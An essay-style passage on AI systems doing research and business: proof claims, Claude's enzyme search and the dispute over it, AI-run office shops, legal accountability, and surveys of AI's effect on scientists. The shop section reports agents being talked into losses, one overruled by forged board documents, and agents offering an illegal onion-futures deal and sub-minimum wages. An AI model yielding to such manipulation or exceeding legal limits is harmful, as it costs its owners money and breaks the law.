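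OpenAI has had to correct its claims before. In October 2025 some of its staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems, and one executive later deleted his post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model had found existing solutions in published papers. In February 2026 the company tried First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. It first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to Harvey (2026) in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The Lean proofs of October are much stronger evidence, because nobody has to trust the company that produced them.

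A correct proof can be of little use to people who can't understand it. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out using that work. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, for the main properties of one part of the construction, and it gathered them from passages throughout the paper.

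Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its maths release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Aaronson expects that people who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some of practical value. Expert attention is the limiting factor for now. That may change, because OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the results, and AI models can help explain them.

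### A new enzyme system in 21 hours

The biology case began with a search that is easy to divide among copies of an AI. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and biologists have turned some into laboratory tools. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* describes how Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude agents survey these enzymes across 1.9 billion clusters of protein sequences. Ordinary search programs find only features someone specified in advance. Human experts can notice others, but they can't read billions of sequences.

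The agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions. They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the best came from jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It had a gene for a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR. According to the session records, Claude found the system by reading the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual.

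This counts a little against Thomas Wolf's view that AI models answer questions but don't think to ask them, since new questions often start with noticing something odd. However, Anthropic's scientists had already decided which family of enzymes was worth searching.

The autonomy that Anthropic advertised in Claude's discovery of an enzyme system applies to the search but not to everything that followed. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic credits Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Dario Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report divides the work into two phases, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) explains. In the first, Claude agents ran the search without human intervention and delivered written reports.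 In the second, people directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

Other biologists dispute whether it was a discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, though it agreed that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase.

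Mestre's team had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

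No published evidence settles the matter. If Mestre and Shipman are right, specialists had unpublished knowledge, like the unwritten techniques that spread among a star scientist's collaborators, and Claude worked out much the same thing from public data in less than a day. That would still be impressive, but it would have added less to what biologists as a whole knew than Anthropic's announcement implied, because Mestre's team would presumably have published its findings eventually.

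The dispute may also harm AI-led science. A company that sells research tools and does its own research competes with the scientists who use its models. Some of them may now hesitate to show such a company their unpublished work, even if Anthropic did nothing wrong.

### Experiments take longer than searches

Anthropic has not established what the new system does. The technical report shows that the repeats are highly active when one such virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, but it does not show that the reverse transcriptase works. The agents finished their search in under a day, but human scientists have to do all the laboratory work. Amodei said Claude might one day run the equipment, "but we aren't doing that today."

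Anthropic had enough money to solve the problem of access. It formed a research group in the spring of 2026 and built its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The laboratory handles no pathogens that can infect people. Claude had a well-funded laboratory with staff ready to test its ideas, which few gifted students have. An equally capable model without such an owner would have had to stop at the list of 20 candidates or persuade somebody else to test them.

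Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields such as mathematics because results there can be checked fairly quickly, while checking in the life sciences is more complicated and expensive. Medicines take the longest to check. According to R&D World, Anthropic has started a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases but has not explained what it would do with a promising drug. A drug company would next begin clinical trials, which need patients, doctors and regulators.

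### An AI shopkeeper

A shop needs customers, suppliers and money, so running one is a better test of the things besides intelligence that other people control than proofs or DNA searches, which require little from strangers. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the agent was nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers in the office's chat system.

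Claudius lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discounts, including one for Anthropic employees, who made up almost all of its customers. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

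Claudius failed in these ways because it lacked ordinary commercial judgement and enough resistance to pressure, not because of fatigue or lack of access. It had the opportunity and the connections, since Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler without telling it. Because the staff played that role, the trial could not show whether real suppliers would have dealt with an AI.

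In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop used stronger models and better tools and mostly stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A better harness likewise improved persistence in PushBench. But the shop's agent still needed people to keep it within the law. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

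The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom in the same month. Reporters persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish, and one of them used forged board documents to overrule a second agent meant to supervise it. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Most customers don't try this hard to ruin a shop, and today's models are stronger. Still, anyone who handles other people's money will eventually meet someone dishonest, and if a company ran a thousand copies of such an agent, that person could try the same trick on every copy.

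### Accounts, contracts and authorship

The shops could trade because companies backed them. American banks must collect a name, address and identification number from each new customer. An AI has no legal identity, so it can spend money only from an account that a person or company opened.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on wrong advice about refunds from the airline's chatbot. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and made the airline pay. The ruling helps an AI used for trade, because customers can rely on what it tells them if its owner must answer for it. But it also gives the owner a reason to limit what the AI may promise, and every limit or human approval reduces the speed and scale that software would otherwise have.

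Credit also goes to people and companies. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor on a patent. The journal *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors must take responsibility for their work. The report on the new enzymes has six authors, all people at Anthropic, although its title attributes the discovery to AI agents.

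A scientist needs credit for papers to get a job and the next grant, but an AI with a rich owner gets its computing power without that credit. For an AI, reputation matters more for getting people to look at its work. OpenAI released its proofs after taking advice from a group of mathematicians that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and the proofs made news around the world within a day. If an unknown amateur had posted 722 manuscripts, few experts would have opened them, though Lean proofs might have changed some minds.

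The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release of the proofs and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that anyone is free to try to solve a mathematical problem, and nobody needed the association's permission. In medicine or banking, by contrast, a regulator's objection can stop a project.

### Ordinary work at research organisations

Famous problems are a small part of what researchers do. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

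The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias limits how much they could gain from writing many drafts and choosing the best.

Epoch tested other companies' models, so its results don't have the same bias as a company's announcement about its own product. But they come from one small organisation with demanding standards, and its staff graded the work by hand. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Average work on a report also matters less if a model will be tried on thousands of problems and a program can pick out the successes, as in mathematics.

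Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it had not seen its AI progress speed up significantly, Decrypt reported that month. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

Under Amdahl's law, if people had to do 88% of the work at their usual speed and AI did the other 12% instantly, the whole job would go only about 1.14 times as fast. The real limit on the speed-up is surely higher, because the 88% includes every change that involved a person, even for one minute. If people's part took a tenth of the time the whole change used to take, those changes could go up to ten times as fast. One therefore can't infer much about the speed-up from the share of changes that involve people without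 also knowing how long they spend on each.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International in November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This gives a different impression from the October statement, but both may be true if the situation changed within weeks, or if AI helped in ways that the October measures missed. Kavukcuoglu gave no number to compare, whereas the October statement referred to a measured trend. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's contribution when they address investors, and to play it down when regulators are worried about self-improving machines.

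### When ideas become cheap

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Among the elite science graduates whom McCabe and colleagues followed, male leaders worked about that many more hours a week than the other men. But those leaders chose to work the extra hours, and a scientist who saves seven hours on paperwork may not spend them on research.

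About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. This fits the enzyme case, where a search that took less than a day produced 20 candidates for people to study. It also fits Amodei's expectation that the speed of the outside world would matter more once intelligence became plentiful.

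A longer backlog can be useful. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year does better with a hundred hypotheses than with twelve, provided someone can tell which ten are best. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions of how they spend their time, and two of the three organisations behind it sell AI or belong to a company that does. Both facts could have inflated the reported hours saved, but neither gave anyone an obvious reason to report that testing had become a problem.

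### The effort of the people who remain

As long as people choose the problems and check the answers, an AI's results also depend on how hard those people try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI help affects that effort in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and others solved them alone. Everyone then got three more problems without AI. The group that had GPT-5 available earlier skipped 20% of these and solved 57%, compared with 11% and 74% for the other group.

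The comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI help could pass that test without being able to do fractions. The rule removed 43 people from the group that worked alone and almost nobody from the AI group. A second experiment instead excluded people based on an easy test given beforehand. The people who had used AI still solved fewer of the final problems (71% against 77%), but the difference in skipping shrank (10% against 7%) and could be due to chance.

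In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less from the start, although the two groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. Participants also weren't paid for right answers, and each session lasted about 15 minutes. These experiments can't show how years of AI help would affect a professional who has to find a sign error on page 40 of a proof. They do give a reason to measure that effect, because people may be tempted to skip such slow checking.
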